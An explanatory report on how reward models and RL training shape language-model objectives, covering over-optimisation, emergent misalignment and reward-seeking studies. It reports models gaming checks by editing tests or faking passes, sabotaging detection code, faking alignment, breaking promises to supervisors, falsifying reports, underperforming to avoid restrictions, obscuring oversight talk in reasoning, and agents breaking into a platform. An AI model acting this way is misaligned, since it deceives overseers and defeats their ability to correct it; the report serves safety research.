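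Some of these differences arise before the reward model is trained on any preferences. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love". One built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* with ten reward models and 54 versions of such questions. They used lists of words that experts had sorted into agency (success, skills) and communion (friends, love). When the question asked for something good, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The underlying language models showed the same split in their token probabilities, even before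 instruction tuning. When the researchers trained their own reward models on the two bases with identical data and settings, the difference appeared again and was hard to remove.

So even someone who had read every human comparison would not know exactly what the reward model rewards.

Researchers have begun to look inside reward models as well. Most interpretability tools trace how activity inside a language model raises or lowers the probability of a token. *reward-lens* (2026) adapts them to trace what raises or lowers the reward, and tests them on two reward models with about 695 pairs of answers each. *RewardExplainer* (2026) relies more on behaviour, learning to explain a reward model from how rewards change when answers are altered. It then uses the explanations to build training data that corrects suspected biases. Researchers have also trained a language model to exploit reward-model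 biases, to test whether auditors could detect it.

### Why the reward does not determine the policy

Suppose we understood the reward model perfectly. We still could not say what a chatbot trained on it would do, because developers usually don't maximise the reward alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

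objective = average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy in training, π_ref is the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and preserves some variety.

This objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, we can rewrite it as

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*),

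where

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. On the right-hand side, the policy appears only in the KL divergence, which is lowest when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

For example, suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The reference policy gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, the first answer keeps its weight of 0.9 and the second gets 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74. After rescaling, the second answer has a probability of 0.45. With β = 0.25, the second answer's weight is 0.1 × e⁴ ≈ 5.46 and its probability is 0.86.

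The reward model scores the second answer higher in both cases, but at β = 0.5 the ideal policy still gives the first answer more often. This follows from the objective, not from a failure of training. A policy that always gave the second answer would get a reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.5 × log 10 = 1.15, which is worse than not training at all. The result also depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy had given both answers a probability of 0.5, the ideal policy at β = 0.5 would give the second answer 88 per cent of the time.

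The formula also shows that adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor, which the rescaling removes. But doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. To predict the policy, we therefore need the reference policy, the reward and the reward's scale relative to β, and we must assume that training got close to the optimum.

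### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model stands in for human judgement, and a policy that pushes its score high enough will start to exploit the model's errors. Beyond some point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse by the standard the score should represent. This is called over-optimisation, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers it unavoidable when the reward comes from a learned model.

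Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling (choosing the answer the proxy scores highest out of n), and checked the results with the gold model.

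The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Under the first formula, the gold reward peaks at d = a/2b, and at twice that value of d, the policy is no better than at the start. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, then confirmed it in an experiment with n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons allowed more improvement. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance.

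Part of the loss has a simple statistical cause. If the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent random error, choosing high-scoring answers also favors answers whose errors happened to raise their scores. If the true reward and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true reward. But the true reward would still rise in that case, just more slowly than the proxy score. The fall that Gao and colleagues observed must have some further cause, such as proxy errors that get worse for unusual answers.

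In these experiments, the KL penalty acted like stopping training early. A policy at a given distance from its starting point had about the same gold reward with or without the penalty. The researchers warned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy should move for a given amount of preference data. They modelled the problem as choosing the best of many random numbers with the help of M comparisons. In this model, the most that a policy can gain grows roughly as

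√min(log M, K),

where K is the KL divergence it may spend. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. The return on data is also very slow. When M rises from 600 to 300,000, the square root of its logarithm rises by only 40 per cent.

The study tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula fitted the peak gold reward well, with an R² of 0.95 to 0.99. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the evidence for the square root comes mainly from the larger proxies. The study selected or reweighted answers from a fixed language model and did not train a policy. Both studies used a network in place of people.

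Over-optimisation limits what we can infer from a high score. If an answer comes from a policy that wasn't trained against the reward model, a high score is decent evidence that people would like it. The same score is weaker evidence after long training against that reward model, because training favours any answer that scores highly, including those the reward model overrates.

### Reading a language model as its own reward model

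We can also run the formula for the ideal policy backwards. Taking logarithms gives

r(y) = β log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. Any language model, paired with a reference, therefore defines an implicit reward: an answer scores highly if the model gives it a higher probability than the reference does. Rafailov and colleagues used this in direct preference optimisation, which puts the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the language model on human choices with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that models trained this way still over-optimise, and that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits them, with GPT-4's judgements as the standard.

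*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for caution about treating the implicit reward as a readout of what the model has learned to value. The researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, with the same data and loss function. The two kinds differed only in how they computed the reward. An explicit model computes it from its internal representation of the prompt and answer, while an implicit one uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

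In one experiment, the preferred answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked the original answers perfectly. The researchers then paraphrased the answers:

| Answers to new prompts | Accuracy of explicit models | Accuracy of implicit models |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so the implicit models ranked the paraphrases almost exactly backwards. Razin and colleagues trace this to the training update. An explicit model's update raises the reward of any answer whose representation is closer to the preferred answer's than to the rejected one's, and paraphrases usually have similar representations. An implicit model's update makes particular tokens more probable, which lowers the probability of other tokens in the same position, including synonyms.

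Other researchers had suggested that implicit models have a harder task because they must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with the puzzle of finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the explicit models, but never produced a correct route.

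The weakness is specific to wording. On new subjects, such as code after training on general chat, implicit reward models did about as well as explicit ones or better. The experiments only used models of up to 8 billion parameters, but in them two kinds of reward model with the same loss function and the same accuracy on the original answers scored the same opinion in opposite ways when it was reworded.

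### Several rewards and several stages

In the ideal case, we can work out what a chatbot's successive stages of training do together. Suppose developers train a model on a reward r₁ with penalty strength β₁, then use the result as the reference for a second stage with r₂ and β₂. The final policy is proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(r₁(y)/β₁ + r₂(y)/β₂).

Training once on the sum of the two scaled rewards would give the same policy. If the first reward is for helpfulness and the second for harmlessness, the final policy depends on them only through this sum, which many other pairs of rewards share. The policy also still depends on pre-training, through π_ref.

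In practice, training stops short of the optimum, so the order of the stages can matter. Developers also train models in many separate environments, such as coding tasks, mathematics problems and conversations, each with its own grader. A grader for code can check whether a program passes its tests, but it does not score the model's replies to requests for medical advice. Any effect the coding reward has on those replies comes from generalisation, which the reward does not determine.

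### Narrow training with broad effects

These side effects can be large. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time. The fine-tuned models praised Nazis, for instance, and gave dangerous medical advice.

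In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the users' messages to request it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Models trained on this version showed no broad misalignment, which suggests that the code alone did not cause the misalignment in the original experiment.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for the same effect in reinforcement learning. They taught a pre-trained model ways to cheat on coding tasks, either through prompts or through further training on documents that described them. One trick is to end the program early with a signal that makes all the tests appear to have passed. They then trained the model on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that were vulnerable to these tricks.

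The model learned to hack, as expected. It also became misaligned in ways that no grader had rewarded. It reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with malicious actors in test scenarios and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12 per cent of cases. Ordinary safety training on chat prompts made it behave well in conversations, but misalignment persisted in tasks where it acted as an agent.

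The most informative result came from runs in which MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model, in its training instructions, that hacking was acceptable. The model still hacked in more than 99 per cent of cases, but its misalignment at the end of training was 75 to 90 per cent lower than without that instruction. The tasks, grader and rewarded behaviour were the same, yet the models generalised very differently. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the pre-trained model associates cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission to cheat breaks this association.

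This is strong evidence that a reward, even together with the behaviour it reinforces, does not determine how a model behaves elsewhere. It is weaker evidence of how often ordinary training produces such misalignment, because the researchers taught the model the hacks and chose environments where those hacks would work.

### How far does reframing help?

This method, called inoculation prompting, requests the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less prone to it afterwards. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it in four settings with supervised fine-tuning. In one, they trained Qwen-2-7B on solutions that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. Adding an instruction such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" during training reduced hacking when the instruction was later removed. With two of the four instructions, the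 model did better than before training, although every solution in its training data was a hack.

The update formula suggests one reason. For the robot in the corridor, the gradient was one minus the probability of the rewarded action, so if an instruction already makes a hack likely, training on the hack should change the model little. This fits the paper's finding that instructions that drew out more bad behaviour before training generally gave better protection, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the instructions also worked on Qwen-2-7B, which had not responded to any of them with a hack before training. The method is also sensitive to wording. In a sycophancy test, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" in one instruction made it much less effective.

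Reframing may also confine the bad behaviour to certain contexts without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This suppressed misalignment on the standard questions, but the misalignment returned under some harmless instructions, such as one telling the model to be a truth-seeking AI. The researchers also re-examined the control experiment with code for legitimate purposes. When they put the test questions in a similar educational frame, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o almost never did.

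Mixing in good data had a similar effect. In GPT-4o models trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, misalignment on the standard questions stayed below 0.4 per cent, even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the misalignment rate was 22.3 per cent for models trained on only 20 per cent insecure code. An evaluation that used only the standard questions would have missed this behaviour and rated the models safe.

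These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, mostly on answers the model had not written itself. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues came closer to this by using GPT-4.1's own answers to train it to answer trivia questions falsely. The model then no longer misbehaved under prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt. Under the exact prompt, it gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on another model's answers. Inoculation may therefore work better in reinforcement learning, but Qwen3-32B showed no such improvement in a similar test.

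### Competing explanations of emergent misalignment

Other groups have since reproduced emergent misalignment in open models, including Qwen, Gemma and Olmo, and with other data, such as bad medical advice. They disagree about its cause.

A popular explanation of emergent misalignment is that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and narrow fine-tuning strengthens the bad ones. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used sparse autoencoders to compare four open models before and after narrow fine-tuning. Features linked to deception, sarcasm and manipulation were stronger afterwards. Steering single features in aligned models produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and steering them in misaligned models brought the rate almost back to normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a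 Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a small set of activation directions that existed before fine-tuning and were common to four unrelated domains. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that talk of an evil persona obscures an ordinary kind of generalisation. They measured how far each test prompt lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores after it.

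Distance may partly be a proxy for how open-ended a prompt is. In three of Li and colleagues' four datasets, the closest prompts were also the most open-ended, and open-ended prompts leave more room for a harmful answer. The insecure code dataset did not show this pattern, but distance still predicted the results there.

The two explanations are partly compatible, since one is about what fine-tuning strengthens and the other about which prompts bring it out. They conflict over whether different datasets strengthen the same thing. Li and colleagues extracted a "misalignment direction" from the activations of each fine-tuned model. In Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on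 medical advice made it more misaligned. The persona study looked for shared directions in the original model rather than the fine-tuned ones, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Both groups found that the format of the data affects misalignment. Li and colleagues wrote the same content as advice or as code, and changing the format alone cut misalignment by about half on average. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the source of their persona features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as instructions and responses did.

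## Can behaviour show which objective a model follows?

The CoinRun researchers had two candidate goals to test. Without such candidates, a natural approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with a policy, or samples of its behaviour, and searches for a reward that the policy would be good at obtaining.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

It is difficult to identify a model's objective from its behaviour because too many rewards fit the same behaviour. The simplest is a reward of zero for everything. Every policy then earns the same total, so every policy is optimal and any behaviour fits.

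*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which rewards remain possible given unlimited data of various kinds. Its theorem on optimal policies assumes that the observed policy takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Any action the policy never takes must then be worse than those it takes, which rules out a reward of zero everywhere unless the policy uses every available action.

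Even under this assumption, much stays open. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, so optimal behaviour can't show whether a delivery is worth 10 or 1,000. A less obvious change is potential shaping. We give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is zero for states that end the task. For every move from a state s to a state s′, we then add

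γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number below one by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay.

For example, suppose a delivery robot starts at a depot. It can drive straight to its garage, which ends the task, or visit a customer first. Let γ be 0.9, and give the customer's address a potential of 10 and the other two places a potential of 0:

| Move | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
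|---|---|---|
| Depot to garage | 4 | 4 |
| Depot to customer | 0 | 9 |
| Waiting at the customer's address | 0 | −1 |
| Customer to garage | 10 | 0 |

Visiting the customer earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original reward and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 under the shaped reward. Under both rewards, driving straight to the garage earns 4, and waiting one step at the customer's address reduces the total for the visit to 8.1. The totals agree because shaping takes away on departure from a place what it added on arrival. Only the potential of the starting point is left over, and that is the same for every route.

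Someone who read the original reward would say that the robot wants to return to its garage after a visit, while someone who read the shaped reward would say that it wants to reach the customer. Potential shaping preserves the best policy in every environment, so observing an optimal robot could not settle the disagreement, and we don't need to settle it if we only want to predict what the robot will do.

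Other ambiguities do affect predictions. Suppose the road to the garage is icy, and the robot ends up in the garage half the time and in a ditch otherwise. A reward of 10 for the garage and 0 for the ditch averages 5, and so does the reverse. Both fit the robot's behaviour on the icy road. When the ice melts and the road always leads to the garage, taking it is worth 10 under the first reward and 0 under the second.

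Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even if the exact long-run value of every action can be worked out from the data, the inferred reward can take any average value for actions whose consequences differ in the new environment. The result requires that the reward can depend on where an action leads, as in the ditch example.

An agent that makes occasional mistakes, and makes worse ones less often, reveals more about its reward than a perfect agent does, because the frequency of each mistake shows how much worse that action is. But to use this information, we have to know exactly how the frequency of a mistake depends on how bad it is, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people rarely fit the standard assumptions. Watching the same agent in several environments can also narrow the range of possible rewards.

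### Recovering a reward from a language model

Researchers have tried inverse reinforcement learning on language models whose training reward they knew, so that they could check the recovered reward against it. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text. They then fitted a reward that scored non-toxic text from the trained model above toxic text from the original model. Errors that put the original model's text higher counted double.

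They checked the recovered rewards on 500 labelled sentences, half of them toxic. The reward from the smaller model classified 84 per cent correctly and the one from the larger model 89 per cent. They also repeated the original training with the recovered reward in place of the true one. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic text on a standard set of prompts fell from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent under the true reward. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7 to 22.3 per cent, compared with 22.2 per cent under the true reward. The agreement for the larger model is weak evidence, because the original training had barely changed that model.

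The ambiguity also appeared in practice. Fitting the reward took 60 rounds, each producing a slightly different version. Eight versions for the smaller model classified sentences about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task, but it is less helpful for finding out what this particular model learned. The researchers had also sorted the text into toxic and non-toxic beforehand, so the experiment shows that a reward can be recovered when we know what to look for.

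In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) skipped this sorting at the first stage. For each prompt, they took one answer from a model trained with human feedback and four from the same model before that training. They then trained a separate network to give the trained model's answer the highest score. To do this well, the network has to learn how much the feedback training raised each answer's probability, which is in effect the implicit reward in direct preference optimisation.

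They tested the method with five known reward models, each of which they had used to train Llama-2-7B. The recovered and true rewards agreed on which of two answers was better in 84 to 88 per cent of cases. Their rank correlation ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. (Beigi and colleagues claim at least 0.89 throughout in their introduction, but their detailed results reach that figure for only one of the five.)

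Even with a high correlation, the recovered rewards could be wrong in the places that matter most for training, so the researchers also trained new models on them. GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers to the originals' 46 to 49 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected if it could not tell them apart. In one comparison of methods, the new model scored an average of 4.41 under the true reward model, compared with 4.55 for the original and 2.15 for the model before training.

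Beigi and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to split the recovered reward into contributions from individual features. They looked for features that added unusually large amounts to the scores of answers already known to exploit the reward. For a reward biased towards length, they found 22 such features, which they grouped into elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. This step needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the exploit, so it is poorly suited to exploits that nobody has anticipated.

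Both studies recovered a score that reproduces much of the effect of training, which could help an auditor who has no access to the original reward. Neither study shows that the trained model pursues that score, since a behavioural objective can be assigned even to an object that pursues nothing, such as the brick in Hubinger and colleagues' example.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

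To tell whether a model follows the objective of serving its users or that of satisfying its grader, researchers must create a case in which the two objectives lead to different behaviour, as with the coin. Observing more answers doesn't help as long as the grader rewards what users want, because both objectives then lead to the same answers.

The easy way to test which objective a model follows is to describe the grader in the prompt, and sometimes this is enough. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But a capable model may not believe such a description, or may recognise it as a test. In another case, a model sided with users against the grader described in its prompt because it reasoned that the real graders would reward this. Its answer alone would have suggested that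 it was putting users ahead of graders.

These examples come from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. It measured how strongly a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. The test prompt did not mention the grader. Instead, the researchers changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, written as if some invented fact were true. The documents described only what graders and others prefer. If they had also described AI models acting on those preferences, the model might simply have copied that behaviour.

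Most of the invented facts concerned harmless points of Python programming style, such as whether to build a list with an explicit loop or with a more compact form called a list comprehension. Suppose a model reads that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts to write more of them. Its objective may be to satisfy the grader, or to serve users if it has inferred that they like comprehensions too.

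Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in early experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law that required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted comprehensions. To prevent this inference, the researchers paired the grader with another authority on the opposite side, which was either users, OpenAI's leadership or the fictional law. They included the law as a control because they expected it to have little influence on coding.

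One fine-tuned copy is still not enough, because it gives no way to tell the influence of the grader from the model's existing habits. A model might write comprehensions 80 per cent of the time after this training because it always did, or because it had just read thousands of documents that mention them. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies read about the same two authorities and the same two styles, and differ in who prefers which. If G is the grader, D is the other authority, and f is a feature such as comprehensions,

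grader gap = rate of f (G prefers f, D prefers the opposite) − rate of f (G prefers the opposite, D prefers f).

A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than it follows the other authority. A model influenced by neither would have a gap of about zero, however often it wrote comprehensions.

When averaging across tasks, Højmark and colleagues measured the gap in log-odds, because differences in percentages are compressed near 0 and 100. Rises from 50 to 59 per cent and from 90 to 99 per cent are both nine points. But the first raises the odds from 1 to about 1.4, a log-odds gap of 0.36, while the second raises them from 9 to 99, a gap of 2.4.

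### The grader gap during o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, from the reinforcement learning that built up the capabilities of OpenAI's o3. None had been through safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three points of style, six pairs of authorities and two assignments of preferences, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

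On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever authority opposed the grader. Gaps between the other authorities stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python problems and on a task in which the model makes a promise to a supervisor. It was smaller and less consistent on tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma and on more realistic programming exercises. Højmark and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that the models may have recalled the documents less often in those settings.

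Better recall could also explain part of the main result. If later checkpoints remembered the documents better, they would appear to favour the grader more even if their preference for it hadn't changed. The flat gaps between the other authorities don't rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and European law would show no gap however well it remembered the documents. Højmark and colleagues checked this and other explanations, such as longer reasoning, and concluded that none accounted for the change.

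Style has no moral weight, so they also tested honesty. New documents described tasks that an agent could complete only by secretly breaking a rule. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its coding task. The table gives the share of trials in which it broke the promise:

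| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The early checkpoint also shows why the second copy matters. Before it read any documents, it broke its promise much more often than 40 per cent of the time. Anyone who looked only at the copy whose grader rewarded completing the task would have seen honesty improve, and might have thought the model was resisting its grader. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in both copies. Comparing the copies removes this shared effect.

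A second test, in which a model faces penalties unless it falsifies regulatory reports, also showed a small gap early and a large one late. In a transcript the researchers chose as an example, the late checkpoint wrote in its reasoning that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure and that the grader would run unit tests. It then made the promise and broke it.

### How far to trust the measure

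To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the gap correctly identified the authority each version was trained to please. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap against users was 81 percentage points for comprehensions. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

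The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the training to please users had worked least well on it. The gap did move towards users compared with the original model. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the sign of a single gap a less reliable guide than a change in the gap between two versions of a model.

Another check used two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where both learned to cheat by editing the tests. For comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose only from 2 to 15. This fits Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed its training more deeply. The documents never mentioned editing tests,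 so a narrow habit of editing tests would not explain why the trained models followed a grader's preference about loops more closely.

This result is hard to use both to validate the method and to learn about cheating. The researchers knew in advance that these models hack their rewards, but a model can do so from habit, without seeking reward. If we already trust the grader gap, the result is evidence that training on hackable tasks produced reward-seeking as well as hacking. If we instead assume that the hackers were reward-seekers, it is evidence that the gap measures what it should.

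Højmark and colleagues list further limits. The rise over training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks. The documents about one authority may have been more believable than those about another, which could bias any single gap, though it should not produce a change between checkpoints. Fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs. They also had to adjust their recipe many times before it worked reliably, so a gap of zero on a new model might only mean that the documents had failed to instil the intended beliefs.

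Readers of the study have also objected that it is odd for a company's leadership to have firm views on quotation marks, and that a model may have had little reason to act on them, especially before any safety training. The honesty test is less open to this objection, because a developer might well demand honesty. Other objections are that the researchers inferred motives from behaviour without examining the models' internals, and that a model might learn to distrust training documents, as models already do with claims in a prompt. The researchers accept that more capable models may see through the documents.

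A large gap doesn't show that a model values reward. One model might care about its grader's approval for its own sake, while another might want something else and satisfy its grader so that developers will not modify it. Both would change their behaviour in the same way when their beliefs about the grader changed. In their summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers state that their definition of reward-seeking does not distinguish between these cases. The two models might behave differently once graders could no longer affect what the second one cares about, but the experiments did not include such a situation. The study therefore does not settle the dispute over whether reward itself becomes a trained system's goal.

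### Metagaming and evaluation awareness

The reasoning of the same o3 checkpoints had already attracted attention. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 report, OpenAI describes a rise in reasoning about how tasks are graded or monitored. The term "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where a player uses knowledge from outside the story to choose a character's action. For a language model, it means reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in its prompt.

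Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is narrower than metagaming. A model can metagame without any view on whether it is in a test, in training or in public use. For example, one model was told not to use code for its calculations. It considered breaking the rule, reasoned that someone could inspect its tool calls, and decided to obey. A model can also metagame badly, by correctly recognising a test of alignment but concluding that the test rewards obedience to harmful instructions.

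During o3's capability training, which included no alignment tasks, the share of alignment tests in which the model generated text identifying the test as an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. This share stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in the test about falsifying reports, metagaming rose steadily while reasoning length hardly changed.

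How often the model referred to being evaluated depended on the test's incentives. In one test, the model learned that OpenAI would not deploy it if it scored above a certain threshold, which gave it a reason to underperform. Its references to being evaluated became much more common during training on this test. A similar increase did not occur in a variant where scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

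A model can metagame without misbehaving or seeking reward, since it might work out what its grader rewards and then ignore it. In one of the alignment tests, reasoning about oversight became more common during training, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

### What a good alignment score is worth

An alignment test is useful to the extent that well-motivated and badly motivated models get different results. Suppose a well-motivated model would keep its promise to the supervisor 95 per cent of the time, whatever it believed about its grader. The late o3 checkpoint kept its promise in 13 per cent of trials when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task. The well-motivated model would then be about seven times as likely as the checkpoint to keep its promise in those trials (0.95/0.13).

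But when the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise in 91 per cent of trials. The ratio is then 0.95/0.91, or 1.04, so a kept promise is almost no evidence of which model we are looking at. A reward-seeking model that recognises a test of honesty will usually expect honesty to be rewarded. As models get better at recognising tests, a good score becomes weaker evidence of good motives, even though the score is accurate.

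The same problem affects training. If developers penalise a reward-seeking model for lying in one kind of test, the model can improve its score by learning that graders penalise lies there. Its behaviour elsewhere would still depend on what it thought was being graded. OpenAI describes the equivalent in deployment, a model that behaves well only where it believes someone is monitoring it.

### What a model's stated reasoning can show

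If a reasoning model's chain of thought shows it working out what its grader will reward, and the model then acts accordingly, that is direct evidence that the model can do this. The reasoning also suggests which of the model's beliefs researchers should try to change in an experiment. It is harder to establish how often a model reasons this way and whether the reasoning causes the action.

On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. The checkpoints must therefore have taken some of these actions without explicit reasoning about graders. Monitors that read a network's activations have also detected awareness of graders that did not appear in the model's text.

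The wording of a chain of thought can also mislead. During o3's training, words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" increasingly came to refer to oversight outside the scenario. OpenAI's researchers discovered this only through extensive manual reading. The model used the name "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. It also switched between "training" and "evaluation", so it was hard to tell which of the two it was treating its situation as. In several cases the researchers could not tell from the chain of thought why the model had taken a misaligned action.

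Investigators still rely on this kind of evidence when something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluation organisation METR judged in August that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Less metagaming in the chain of thought is not always a good sign either. OpenAI compared the last capability checkpoint of o3 with the released model, which had also gone through alignment training. Metagaming fell only slightly on an impossible coding task, from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent of samples. On the test that gave the model a reason to underperform, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

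The test about falsifying reports looks like a success by comparison. Metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI says it cannot yet tell whether the model learned to be honest for good reasons or learned to stop writing about its graders.

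## What does a benchmark score reveal about a model?

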